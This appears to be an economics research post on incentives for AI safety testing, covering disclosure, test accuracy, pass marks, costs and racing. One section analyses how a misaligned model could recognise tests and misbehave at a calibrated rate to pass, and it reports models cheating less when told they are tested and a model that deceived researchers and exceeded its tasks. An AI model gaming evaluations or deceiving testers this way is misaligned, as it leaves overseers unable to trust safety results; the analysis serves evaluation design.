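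In the approval version, suppose the ordinary developer can design its own test for free and prove any result to the regulator. A perfect test would give it a 60% chance of approval. It does better with a lenient test that, out of 100 models, passes all 60 safe ones and 15 of the 40 unsafe ones. Of the 75 that pass, 80% are safe, which is just enough for release. The lenient test raises the developer's expected earnings from 30 to 37.5. Society gains 100 from each safe model released and loses 400 on each unsafe one, so its net gain is zero, compared with an average of 60 per model under the perfect test.

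Nobody lies in this example, and the regulator knows how lenient the test is. Escudé shows that the receiver does best when the sender can verify only conclusive good news. A half-informative test then doesn't help the sender, which has to find out the truth to be believed. The perfect certificate in the running example has this property, because a developer gains nothing by showing that its model is probably safe.

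### When nobody knows whether the developer has evidence

Because tests cost money in the hidden-testing game, customers wonder whether a silent developer has tested. They might also wonder whether it has usable results, since the laboratory may have been fully booked, or the results may have come back late or inconclusive. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, looked for reasons why managers might withhold information that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. In the model that became standard, managers have the information only with some probability, and those who lack it cannot prove that they lack it. Some managers in this model hide bad news even though disclosure is free.

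Suppose that half the developers of safe models and half the developers of unsafe ones have perfect evidence about their models, and that certifying it costs nothing. Of 100 models, 30 are provably safe, and their developers certify them. The other 70 include 20 that their developers know are unsafe and 50 whose safety nobody knows, of which 30 are safe. Customers can't tell these two groups apart, so they give each of the 70 models a 30/70, or 43%, chance of being safe. In the market version, a developer that knows its model is unsafe earns 21.4 when it should earn nothing. That money comes from the 50 uninformed developers, each of which earns 21.4 for a model worth 30 on average.

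With a continuous range of quality, informed developers disclose only results above a cutoff. If u now stands for the chance that a developer has no evidence and quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cutoff is √u/(1 + √u). Golding derived this formula three years before Dye's paper, for firms whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. If a quarter of developers have no evidence, the cutoff is one-third. Even if only 4% have none, informed developers hide the worst sixth of results. The cutoff falls to zero, which means full disclosure, only when customers are certain that the developer has evidence.

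Smith points out that this cutoff is always below the average quality. Silent developers are a mixture of uninformed ones, whose models are average, and informed ones with bad news, so customers pay less for a silent developer's model than for an average one. Any developer that can prove its model is average or better will therefore do so. If disclosure is costly, though, developers with above-average models may also stay silent. Cost is therefore a better explanation for a developer withholding a good result than customers' doubt about whether it has a result.

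The two obstacles can occur together. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), senders pay to disclose and can also feign ignorance, and either is enough to prevent full disclosure. If certification were expensive, a rule that only forced developers to say whether they had evidence would therefore not lead them to disclose all of it.

Inconclusive results also make the uninformed developer less willing to pay. Suppose that one test in five gives no result, whether or not the model is safe. If every developer tests, 12 safe and 40 unsafe models in every 100 lack a certificate, so μ is 0.23 instead of zero, and the most a developer will pay falls from 30 to about 18.5. Not testing is now an equilibrium at costs above 9.6, instead of 12. The example's cost of 10 is just above this new threshold, so the ordinary developer, which was certain to test when every test gave a result, might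 now not test.

Unreliability also affects the choice of test. In *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2022), a sender designs a free test that yields evidence only some of the time, and a receiver accepts a project only if its expected quality is above a cutoff the sender doesn't know. If the test is reliable enough, the sender chooses the same test whether or not the receiver can see the choice. If it is unreliable, the sender uses a pass/fail test and sets a higher pass mark when the choice is hidden.

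In the example above, an uninformed developer would gain 30 − 21.4 = 8.6 if it were believed when it says that it has no evidence. Golding considers whether a firm could earn that trust by always publishing its bad results. It might, particularly if its contracts last for several periods. But a firm trusted for its record will be tempted to hide an especially bad result, and it can always claim that it never ran the test.

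News from other sources can also prompt disclosure. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, find that when investors learn of bad news independently, managers may disclose information showing that things are not as bad as feared. Similarly, an AI developer that had kept quiet about a mediocre test result might publish it after a public incident with its model. Outsiders could then infer that it had withheld the result.

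### What AI developers know before they test

There seems to be little public evidence on how well AI developers can predict the results of their own safety tests. Developers know more than a regulator because they choose the training data, run internal tests during development, and have seen how earlier models behaved, but they may still not know whether the model is safe.

One reason for doubt is that the tests leave much uncertain about what a model can do. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats a dangerous-capability test as an estimate of the lower bound of a model's abilities. If testers get a model to do something dangerous, its developer knows that it can, but if they fail, a more skilled team might still succeed. The paper also argues that investment in such tests is very small compared with the value of the information they provide.

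Another difficulty with testing how a model behaves is that the model may notice the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* reproduces a case in which Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 correctly recognised that it was being tested and decided not to misbehave. The paper warns that an advanced system trying to deceive its evaluators might hide its actions, or prefer misbehaviour that could pass for an honest mistake. A developer could then get good results from many internal tests and still be wrong about its model.

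Smith suggests that Dye's model suits firms running clinical trials, because trial results arrive at unknown times and investors may not know whether the firm has them. It suits earnings forecasts less well, because a firm almost certainly knows something about its own earnings. An AI developer is probably somewhere in between. It likely has a fair idea of what its model can do on familiar tasks, but knows much less about how the model will behave in situations nobody has tried.

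The laboratories' records could help show whether developers know their risk. Developers that know it order a test only when they expect to pass, so nearly all the models tested should pass. If developers know nothing about their risk, models should fail at the rate 1 − p, or 40% for the ordinary developer. Frequent failures would show that developers were often surprised, but a high pass rate would not be conclusive, because an easy test would also produce one.

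Partial knowledge also restores some of the incentive to test that visibility removed, because ordering a test becomes a sign of confidence. Suppose that half of all developers privately put their chance of safety at 0.9 and the other half at 0.3, so that the average is still 0.6. The test costs 10, and customers can see who orders one. If only the optimistic developers test, customers conclude that an untested model has a 30% chance of being safe, and its developer earns 15. An optimistic developer expects 45 − 10 = 35 from testing, so it tests, while a pessimistic one expects only 15 − 10 = 5 and doesn't.

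Hidden testing would still produce more certificates here. At a cost of 10, both groups would test because the pessimists could hide their failures, and 60 models in 100 would be certified, compared with 45 when testing is visible. A regulator considering a public register of tests would therefore need to know how well developers can predict their results. If they cannot predict them at all, the register could end voluntary testing in a market that accepts untested models. If they can predict them fairly well, the main loss is the tests that pessimistic developers would have run in secret, some of which would have shown their models to be safe.

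## Setting the pass mark when the test makes mistakes

We have assumed so far that the test makes no mistakes, but real tests pass some unsafe models and fail some safe ones. Suppose the laboratory's test passes 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, so its false-pass rate, q, is 30%. If 100 ordinary models are all tested, 57 of the 60 safe models pass, and so do 12 of the 40 unsafe ones. A certified model then has a 57/69 chance of being safe, or about 0.83, and the regulator approves it. If q is 40%, 16 unsafe models pass and the chance falls to 57/73, or about 0.78. The regulator then blocks even certified models, so if every developer has its model tested, none of them gains by paying for the test.

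Bayes' rule is easier to use here in the form of odds:

odds of safety after a pass = p/(1 − p) × (pass rate of safe models)/(pass rate of unsafe models).

The odds that the ordinary developer's model is safe start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, and release requires odds of 80 to 20, or 4. The test must therefore pass safe models at least 4/1.5, or 2.67, times as often as unsafe ones. If it passes 95% of safe models, then q, the share of unsafe models it passes, can be at most about 36%.

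A test that is good enough for approval may still not be worth its cost. With q at 30%, releasing the certified models brings society 57 × 100 − 12 × 400 = 900, or 9 for each model tested, compared with 60 under a perfect test. Since the test costs 10, society loses 1 on each model tested. But a developer that doesn't know whether its model is safe expects 0.69 × 50 − 10 = 24.5, more than the 20 it would expect from a perfect test.

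Many tests produce a score, so someone has to choose the pass mark. A higher mark fails more unsafe models but also more safe ones. In the example, society gains 1.6 when the false-pass rate falls by one percentage point and loses 0.6 when the pass rate of safe models falls by one point. Raising the mark is therefore worthwhile as long as the pass rate of safe models falls by less than 2.67 points for each point the false-pass rate falls. A mark that passed 80% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones would raise society's gain, before the cost of the test, from 9 to 32.

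### When a higher price repairs a weak test

A developer that knows its model is unsafe would never order a perfect test, but it may order an imperfect one in the hope of passing. If the regulator approves certified models, the unsafe developer expects to gain qV − c, which is 15 − c when q is 30%. The safe developer expects to gain 0.95V − c, or 47.5 − c. At any cost between 15 and 47.5, only the safe developer takes the test, so every certified model is safe. At the example's cost of 10, the unsafe developer also takes the test, because it expects to gain 5.

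Raising the test's cost from 10 to 16 would thus help society a great deal, even if the test became no more accurate. Only the 60 safe models would take the test, and 57 would pass. After paying for the tests, society would gain (5,700 − 960)/100 = 47.4 per model, instead of losing 1.

When the test is imperfect, then, a developer's willingness to pay for it can itself be evidence of safety, as costly signals are evidence of quality in Spence's model. The difference is that safe and unsafe developers pay the same price here, but an unsafe developer is less likely to pass.

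When q is 40%, a test costing between 20 and 47.5 separates safe developers from unsafe ones. At a cost of 10, the regulator would block certified models if every developer took the test, but if only safe developers took it, unsafe ones would want to take it too. In the mixed equilibrium, about 89% of unsafe developers take the test and the regulator approves half of the certified models, which leaves unsafe developers indifferent between testing and not testing.

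There is also an equilibrium in which nobody tests, because the regulator would assume that any certificate came from an unsafe developer. Criterion D1 rules out this equilibrium, although it was inconclusive when certificates were perfect. A safe developer would gain from testing if the regulator approved more than 21% of certified models, and an unsafe developer only if it approved more than 50%. The regulator should therefore attribute an unexpected certificate to a safe developer.

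The timing of the payment also matters, because only money that a developer would lose by failing deters it from gambling on the test. Suppose the laboratory charges 6 in advance and another 10 if the model passes. The unsafe developer expects to gain 0.3 × (50 − 10) − 6 = 6, so it takes the test, although it would have refused to pay all 16 in advance. A charge for failing is a better deterrent. If the test costs 10 and failing costs another 8, the unsafe developer expects to pay an extra 5.6, which is more than the 5 it would otherwise expect to gain. The safe developer expects to pay only 0.4 more.

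Retakes are another danger. Suppose an unsafe developer can repeat the test in secret, with a fresh 30% chance of passing each time. If each attempt costs 10 and certificates still bring approval, the developer will keep trying until it passes. That takes 3.3 attempts on average and leaves an average net gain of about 17. But once every unsafe model has a certificate, the certificate carries no information. A price above 15 per attempt prevents this, because even a single attempt would lose money on average. The laboratory could also print the number of attempts on the certificate.

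All this depends on V being fairly small. If a release is worth $5 billion to the developer, a test with a 30% false-pass rate would have to cost more than $1.5 billion to deter unsafe developers from gambling on a pass. If the test cost $10 million, its false-pass rate would have to be below 0.2%. For the most valuable models, deterrence probably has to come almost entirely from the test's accuracy. Unsafe developers may also gain more from release, perhaps because they saved time by skimping on safety. If they gain more than 3.2 times as much as safe developers, no price will deter them without also deterring safe developers.

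Differences in wealth cause a similar problem. A rich company that badly wants to be first may not care much about losing 16, while a small company with a safe model may be unable to raise that much.

A higher price also achieves nothing if developers don't know whether their models are safe. Each of them then has a 69% chance of passing and will pay up to 34.5, so raising the cost from 10 to 16 deters nobody and increases society's loss per model from 1 to 7. A higher price can deter some developers if they have partial knowledge. Suppose half put their chance of safety at 0.9 and half at 0.3, as in the earlier example. Their chances of passing are then 88.5% and 49.5%, so a cost between about 25 and 44 deters only the less confident half.

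### The pass mark that sellers choose

If developers can choose among tests, they also choose how hard the test is. DeMarzo and colleagues study this choice for a seller that doesn't know the quality of its product. The seller picks a test in secret, and the test may give no result. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if it discloses the result, and they pay what they expect the product to be worth. The paper's main result, the minimum principle, is that the seller chooses the test and disclosure rule that minimize the price a seller gets if it discloses nothing.

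Sellers have a reason to switch tests unless they are already using the one that gives the lowest price for a product without a result. This holds even though a seller may end up disclosing nothing and receiving that price. Suppose buyers expect sellers to use test A and pay 40 for a product without a result, but would pay only 35 if they knew the seller was using test B. When buyers know which test a seller uses, they adjust their prices, so the seller earns the same on average from either. But a seller that secretly switches to B still gets 40 when it stays silent, so it earns more on average, and buyers can't go on expecting A.

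Sellers prefer accurate and reliable tests, which lower the price buyers will pay when a seller discloses no result. But sellers have no reason to pay for fine distinctions among good results. They would disclose all of those results anyway, so the distinctions don't affect that price. If a simple pass/fail test is cheaper or more likely to give a result, DeMarzo and colleagues expect it to dominate the market.

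Sellers also set the pass mark too low. When quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a quarter of tests give no result, they choose the earlier cutoff of one-third, which is also the price of an uncertified product. A product of quality 0.4 then passes and sells for the certified price of 0.67, although 0.33 would be closer to its true value. A planner who wanted to minimise the average squared difference between price and quality would set the mark at 0.58. This is halfway between the resulting prices, 0.79 for certified products and 0.37 for uncertified ones. If the planner banned lower marks, sellers would choose 0.58.

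When testing costs differ between sellers, DeMarzo and colleagues find that a standard somewhat above the one sellers choose has another benefit. Fewer sellers take the test, so total spending on testing falls, yet buyers are better informed. The argument for a higher standard may be stronger for AI, because the planner in their model treats overpricing and underpricing as equally bad, whereas in the running example an unsafe release does four times as much harm to society as a safe one does good.

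A monopoly certifier sets a higher pass mark than sellers would because its fee deters some sellers from taking the test, not because it cares more about accuracy. With fewer sellers tested, buyers have less reason to suspect a seller without a certificate. They therefore pay more for uncertified assets, which raises the most profitable pass mark. In the paper's numerical example, an asset is equally likely to be good or bad. When sellers design the test, 47% of them take it, and they pass if the chance that the asset is good is above 43.9%. Under a monopolist, 30% take it and the mark is 46.6%. If a regulator forced the mark higher, the monopolist might raise its fee, which would reduce testing further.

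The monopolist's pass mark can also be very low. In a 1999 model by Lizzeri, which DeMarzo and colleagues treat as a special case, sellers have no costs besides the fee and the test always gives a result. The monopolist then chooses the lowest possible pass mark, so buyers learn nothing.

These sellers earn more whenever buyers think better of the product, as in the market version. In the approval version, an uninformed developer again wants the most lenient test that still brings approval. Among tests that pass 95% of safe models, that test has a false-pass rate of about 36%.

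A developer with favourable private information may prefer a harder test. DeMarzo and colleagues consider sellers that already know something about their quality, and look at equilibria in which the choice of test reveals what they know. Sellers with good news choose tests that are harder to pass, so that the others won't imitate them. A regulator could therefore learn something from a developer's choice of laboratory, even before seeing the result.

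### Testing the work or the result

A laboratory could also certify the safety work that a developer has done, such as the time its experts spent trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. Other industries certify both products and the work behind them. The ENERGY STAR label depends on an appliance's measured energy use, while organic labels depend on farming methods rather than tests of the food. Camboni and Carnehl (2025), in *Inputs or Outputs*, ask which kind of test leads to the best products when some producers get more quality than others from the same amount of work.

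Suppose half of developers produce 2 units of safety per unit of work and the other half produce 3. If a test of outputs requires 10 units of safety, the less productive developers must do 5 units of work to pass. The more productive developers need to do only 3.3 units of work, and so "coast on their talent", as Camboni and Carnehl put it. If a test of inputs requires 6 units of work, both groups work equally hard and produce 12 and 18 units of safety.

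But buyers value safety, and a certificate of work doesn't guarantee any particular amount of it. If buyers expect both groups to have certificates, they pay the average, 15, which is enough to cover 6 units of work if those cost 14. If buyers assume that any certificate comes from a less productive developer, they pay only 12, and neither group does the work. The buyers' assumption is then never tested, because nobody gets a certificate.

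Camboni and Carnehl show that the best pass/fail test for a designer worried about this combines the two. A producer passes if its output reaches a high bar, or if its output reaches a lower bar and the producer has done a required amount of work. The lower bar guarantees that even pessimistic buyers value the certificate.

Camboni and Carnehl's tests measure output without error. If behavioural tests for AI are unreliable, evidence about safety work becomes more useful. Suppose the test with a 40% false-pass rate, which was too weak for approval, is combined with a work requirement that 90% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones meet, independently of their test results. Of 100 models, about 51 safe and 10 unsafe ones would satisfy both conditions, so a certified model would have an 84% chance of being safe. However, Camboni and Carnehl assume that producers can hide work but can't invent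 it. A developer might well be able to document a lot of safety work that did little good, and then the share of unsafe models meeting the requirement could be much higher than 60%.

### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* uses this case to explain how an AI system could pass a safety test without being safe. The paper assumes only that the system behaves as if it were reasoning strategically, not that it is conscious or has desires.

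In the paper's example, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, in which case it aims to insert security flaws into the code once in use. The company deploys it only if no test reveals a flaw. How much a clean record proves depends on how a misaligned assistant behaves:

- If it inserts a flaw 1% of the time whatever the circumstances, it has almost no chance of passing. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that the assistant is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000.
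- If it can always recognise a test, it passes every time, and the chance that it is misaligned stays at 50%.
- If it can't distinguish tests from real use at all, its best strategy is to insert a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks. It then passes about 37% of the time and, if deployed, inserts about 10 flaws.

The false-pass rate is therefore 37% even when the assistant cannot recognise the tests. Running more tests would reduce this rate only slightly, because the assistant would misbehave less often to compensate. With 2,000 tests, it would still pass about 37% of the time, but it would insert only about 5 flaws after deployment. The tests therefore catch some misaligned systems and limit the harm from the rest. *Friend or Foe* (2025) describes a related model in which enough unrecognisable tests achieve the best possible outcome through these two effects.

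Partial recognition can be as damaging as full recognition. Suppose the assistant sometimes sees clear proof that it is in real use, but never sees proof that it is in a test. It can behave well until it sees that proof, and then no number of tests will catch it. If it instead sees proof only in tests, a task without proof is probably real, so the assistant misbehaves on such tasks, and a test that gives no proof may catch it.

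Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when someone asks them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best. But a model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it.

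The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that it calls very tentative. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

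A change of that size could ruin a test. Suppose a laboratory runs ten independent trials and fails any model that cheats in at least one. A model that cheats 34% of the time passes about 2% of the time, but one that cheats 7% of the time passes about 48% of the time. The false-pass rate would rise from well below the 36% limit to well above it. But this result comes from a single task, and in real tests the model isn't normally told that it is being tested.

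Tests can also make the opposite error and fail safe models. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. If misunderstanding a test's purpose made safe models fail, that too would make the test less useful for approval. With only 60% of safe models passing, the false-pass rate could be no higher than 22.5%.

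Other findings leave the size of the problem unclear. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others, but the paper found no systematic effect of this awareness on outcomes. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for saying little about whether this made the model look safer or less safe.

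A laboratory cannot find the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use by averaging more test results. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) prove that two models can have the same average score even if one behaves identically everywhere and the other behaves well only under test. In one of their examples, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%, but in 25% of real use. To estimate the gap, a tester has to compare behaviour in test-like and realistic conditions. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes one way to make tests more realistic, by starting them from real past conversations with identifying details removed.

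The table shows the most an uninformed developer with p = 0.6 would pay for a test at different false-pass rates. It assumes that testing is hidden, that 95% of safe models pass, and that customers and the regulator know the error rates and expect every developer to test.

| False-pass rate | Chance that a certified model is safe | Most it would pay, approval version | Most it would pay, market version |
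|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 28.5 | 26.5 |
| 30% | 0.83 | 34.5 | 25.2 |
| 40% | 0.78 | 0 | 24.4 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0 | 22.1 |
| 95% | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

In the market version, the certificate gradually loses value as the test gets worse. In the approval version, a worse test gives the developer a better chance of passing, so the developer will pay more for the certificate until the regulator stops accepting it, at which point its value drops to zero.

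That drop happens only if the regulator knows how bad the test is. Suppose it believes the false-pass rate is 30%, but 60% of unsafe models pass because they recognise the test. The regulator keeps approving certified models, and society loses 39 per model tested, before counting the cost of the test. A developer that knew the true rate would pay up to 40.5 for this test, more than for one whose false-pass rate the regulator knew. A higher price might not keep out unsafe models, because their developers' own tests may have wrongly passed them too.

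## Estimating what a real safety test costs and what it is worth

The example's figures are invented, and real figures are incomplete. Researchers publish some of their computing costs, and auditing specialists have given rough price ranges. Developers seem to publish almost nothing about the cost of delay, which may be the largest part of c.

### Computing and expert staff

A single trial can cost less than a dollar. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of groups of AI agents, puts a run of 50 trials on a coding task at $40.76, nearly all of it for access to the models. The cost of a whole test depends on how rare the failures are. If a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it happen, which would cost about $2,400 at that price. If the rate is one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 trials, which would cost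 about $245,000. Both figures assume that the model doesn't recognise the test.

Tests with longer tasks cost more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that researchers spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine sets of agent tasks once each. Running them eight times to show how consistent the results are would cost about $320,000. Researchers have shortened simple question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 or more while keeping the models in nearly the same order, but the reduction for agent tasks is at most a factor of about 3.5. Even that reduction may not carry over to safety tests, because a small sample of tasks can rank models correctly and still miss a rare dangerous action.

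Saving on computing can also make a model look safer than it is. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that changing the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability. A dangerous model could therefore pass because the tester stopped too early. In the running example, each percentage point added to the false-pass rate costs society $1.6 million per ordinary model tested, as long as the regulator still accepts the certificate. An extra $1 million of computing would pay for itself if it lowered that rate by about 0.6 of a point.

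METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the resources one outside investigation used. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to hack Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices finding out how. They used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, and METR took no payment.

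This was an investigation of an incident, not a test before release, but some of the work would be similar. The team had more than a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents. Even at an assumed $3,000 a day, 18 person-days on site would cost $54,000, far less than the computing, though the team's work elsewhere would add to this. The credits may have cost OpenAI less than $400,000 if the computers would otherwise have been idle.

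*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates the cost of complete outside audits "with very high uncertainty". A basic audit lasting several weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest of the paper's four levels, which require continuous access and specialised technical checks, could cost several million dollars a year. Such audits examine a company's safety and security practices as well as its models, so these figures are only a rough guide to the cost of testing one model.

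### Access, developer time and delay

Secure access seems to have no separate public price. OpenAI gave METR office space, unredacted transcripts and unusually high limits on how fast the team could query OpenAI's models. OpenAI staff also answered questions, assembled datasets and checked the report for confidential information. All this takes time from people who could be working on the next model.

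METR had planned to be on site for two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice to clear up questions about the data and provide more of it, so the team spent six days on site between 29 July and 16 August. The report came out on 26 August, four weeks after the first visit started. If a release had been waiting for the report, the delay could have cost far more than the credits.

How much more depends on how long a model sells before a better one replaces it. Suppose the developer in the example earns its 50 evenly over 25 weeks, and the next model arrives on the same date even if this one is delayed. Each week of delay then costs 2, so a four-week delay costs 8. The example's c of 10 could break down as follows, in millions of dollars.

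| Part of c | Amount | Basis | Does it recur with each model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.4 | METR's credits | Yes |
| Outside experts and certificate | 1.0 | Second audit level in *Frontier AI Auditing* | Mostly |
| Secure access and developer's staff | 0.6 | Assumed | Staff time does, but much of the set-up doesn't |
| Four weeks' delay | 8.0 | Assumed loss of 2 a week | Yes |

An outsider who paid the laboratory's whole bill here would cover 1.4 of the developer's total cost of 10. For a release worth $5 billion, the same four-week delay would cost $800 million, while the bill might still be a few million. Letting testers start on an early version of the model could therefore help the developer more than a grant, although the results might not hold for the final version.

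Real selling periods can be short. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). At that pace, a four-week test would take up most of a model's time as the company's newest. Society may lose less from the delay than the developer does, because some of the lost sales go to competitors, but customers also wait longer for a useful product.

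### What a new model makes the developer pay for again

A laboratory can reuse its test tasks, software and secure rooms, but it has to run the tests again for each new model, and experts have to look for new weaknesses. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists eight past METR assessments between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month.

*Frontier AI Auditing* expects automation and spreading set-up costs over more audits to make each audit cheaper, but warns that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, an undated talk, gives another reason to expect recurring costs. An AI ability gets cheaper to run soon after it first appears, so testing for last year's abilities gets cheaper too, but thorough and timely testing for new abilities remains expensive,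 perhaps millions of dollars a year.

Some of the repetition is avoidable. Hugging Face describes how a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run much the same tests on the same models, because they publish only summary scores that the others cannot build on. Sharing full records would let later groups spend their money on new tests, but it could also help a developer train its next model to pass.

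### What the developer gets for its money

A test can pay for itself through sales, approval, avoided liability or the chance to repair a fault. The earlier thresholds cover sales and approval. For an ordinary developer that doesn't know its risk, a secret test adds 12 in sales when nobody else tests, and a test that wins approval adds 30.

Avoided liability makes a test more valuable only if a bad result changes what the developer does. Suppose releasing an unsafe model costs the developer L in damages and lost reputation. In the market version, if nobody else tests, a developer whose model fails a secret test can still release it without a certificate and earn 30 before these losses. If L is 20, the developer releases the model anyway, and the test is still worth 12. If L is 40, the developer withdraws the model and avoids a net loss of 10. Models fail 40% of the time, so this adds 4 to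 the test's value, for a total of 16.

A test can be worth more to a developer if it shows what is wrong with a model that fails. Suppose the developer can then fix and retest the model for 20. In the approval version, the ordinary developer earns 50 − 20 = 30 on each of the 40% of models that fail at first, so the most it will pay for the test rises from 30 to 42. The trusted developer still won't pay anything if the regulator approves its untested models, because it can release a faulty model for 50 without repairing it.

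Tests can change a release, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, writes that in internal tests the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

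In the simplest market version, a developer that fails a private test releases its model anyway and says nothing. OpenAI instead cancelled its release, presumably because it expected to lose more from releasing the model than it would earn, or because it cared about the harm for other reasons. It may have sacrificed less than it appears, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and OpenAI gave up only the extra earnings from a better version. We also can't tell from this case how often bad results stop a release, because a cancelled launch makes the news and a launch that went ahead despite worrying tests might not.

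### What the test is worth to society

A perfect test is worth the difference between what society expects with it and without it. With the test, society releases only safe models and gains pG on average. Without it, society has to release the model untested, which brings pG − (1 − p)H, or block it, which brings nothing. If it chooses the better of the two, the value of the test is

pG − max{0, pG − (1 − p)H} = min{pG, (1 − p)H}.

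For the ordinary developer, the test is worth min{60, 160} = 60. The regulator would block the model without a test, so the test is valuable because it lets safe models through. For the trusted developer, the test is worth min{90, 40} = 40, because it stops unsafe models that the regulator would otherwise have released. The value peaks at 80 when p is 0.8, where the regulator is indifferent between releasing and blocking.

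These values apply only if someone would block an untested ordinary model. In a market without a regulator, customers might buy it anyway, and society would then lose 100. A test that kept unsafe models off that market would be worth 160.

An uninformed developer seeking approval compares the test's cost with its own gain. The ordinary developer will pay up to 30, so it won't buy a test that costs between 30 and 60, even though society would gain from it. The trusted developer will pay nothing if the regulator approves untested models, so it won't buy even a test that costs 10 and is worth 40 to society.

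A test can also be worth more to the developer than to society. If p is 0.99, a perfect test is worth only 4 to society. But if the regulator expects every developer to test, and so treats a missing certificate as a sign of failure, the developer will pay up to 49.5 for the test. Developers would then spend too much on tests.

An imperfect test can change the ranking of the two developers. The earlier test, which passed 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, was worth only 9 for an ordinary developer's model. It is worth 23.5 for a trusted developer's model, because releasing only the certified models brings society 73.5 on average, compared with 50 if the regulator releases them all untested. If the test costs 10, its benefit to society exceeds its cost only for the trusted developer's models, but the ordinary developer is the one that will buy it.

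### Harm that falls on other people

The developer counts V instead of G and ignores harm to others unless somebody makes it pay for that harm. Guerreiro and colleagues study how this affects testing before a wide release. Their model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its AI model to everyone or run a trial with a limited number of users. A trial with more users is more likely to reveal the risks. In the second period, the developer decides whether to release the AI model widely or withdraw it. Each additional user adds a little to the harm every household suffers.

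Suppose there are 100 households and each would pay 10 for the model. If the developer suffers the same harm as one household, it skips the trial whenever it expects less than 10 of harm to itself from each user. A planner who counts the harm to all 100 households and the developer would skip the trial only if that figure were below 10/101, or about 0.1. If the figure is between 0.1 and 10, the developer releases the model without the trial that the planner would want first. If the developer suffers no harm, it never runs a trial.

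The developer's optimism widens the gap. When the developer does run a trial, it also includes more users than the planner would, because it undercounts the harm the trial can do.

Guerreiro and colleagues leave out fixed testing costs. They note that including these costs would create a range in which some models are neither released nor tested, and that this range would differ for the developer and the planner. In the running example, the ordinary developer's model falls into this range when a test costs between 30 and 60.

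An optimistic developer expects to pay little for damage, so taxing the harm doesn't close the gap. If the tax depends on developers' stated beliefs, they will pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. In the 2025 version of the paper, the best available tax leads to the right final release decision, but it sets one rate for the trial even though developers with different beliefs respond differently.

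Guerreiro and colleagues report that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a company would hold back a model to learn about its risks to society. They now cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example. In their economic model, a developer does this only if it bears some of the harm itself, so the example suggests that at least one developer does, or behaves as if it does.

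### Racing to release

Competition can make a test more expensive for each developer than for the industry. Suppose two developers are equally likely to finish first, and the first to release earns 50 while the second earns 30. A developer that tests will fall behind a rival that doesn't. Testing therefore lowers a developer's expected earnings from 40 to 30 if the rival skips the test, and from 50 to 40 if the rival tests. Either way, it costs the developer 10 on top of the price of the test. But if both test, neither falls behind, and each expects to earn 40 before paying for the test, the same as if neither had tested.

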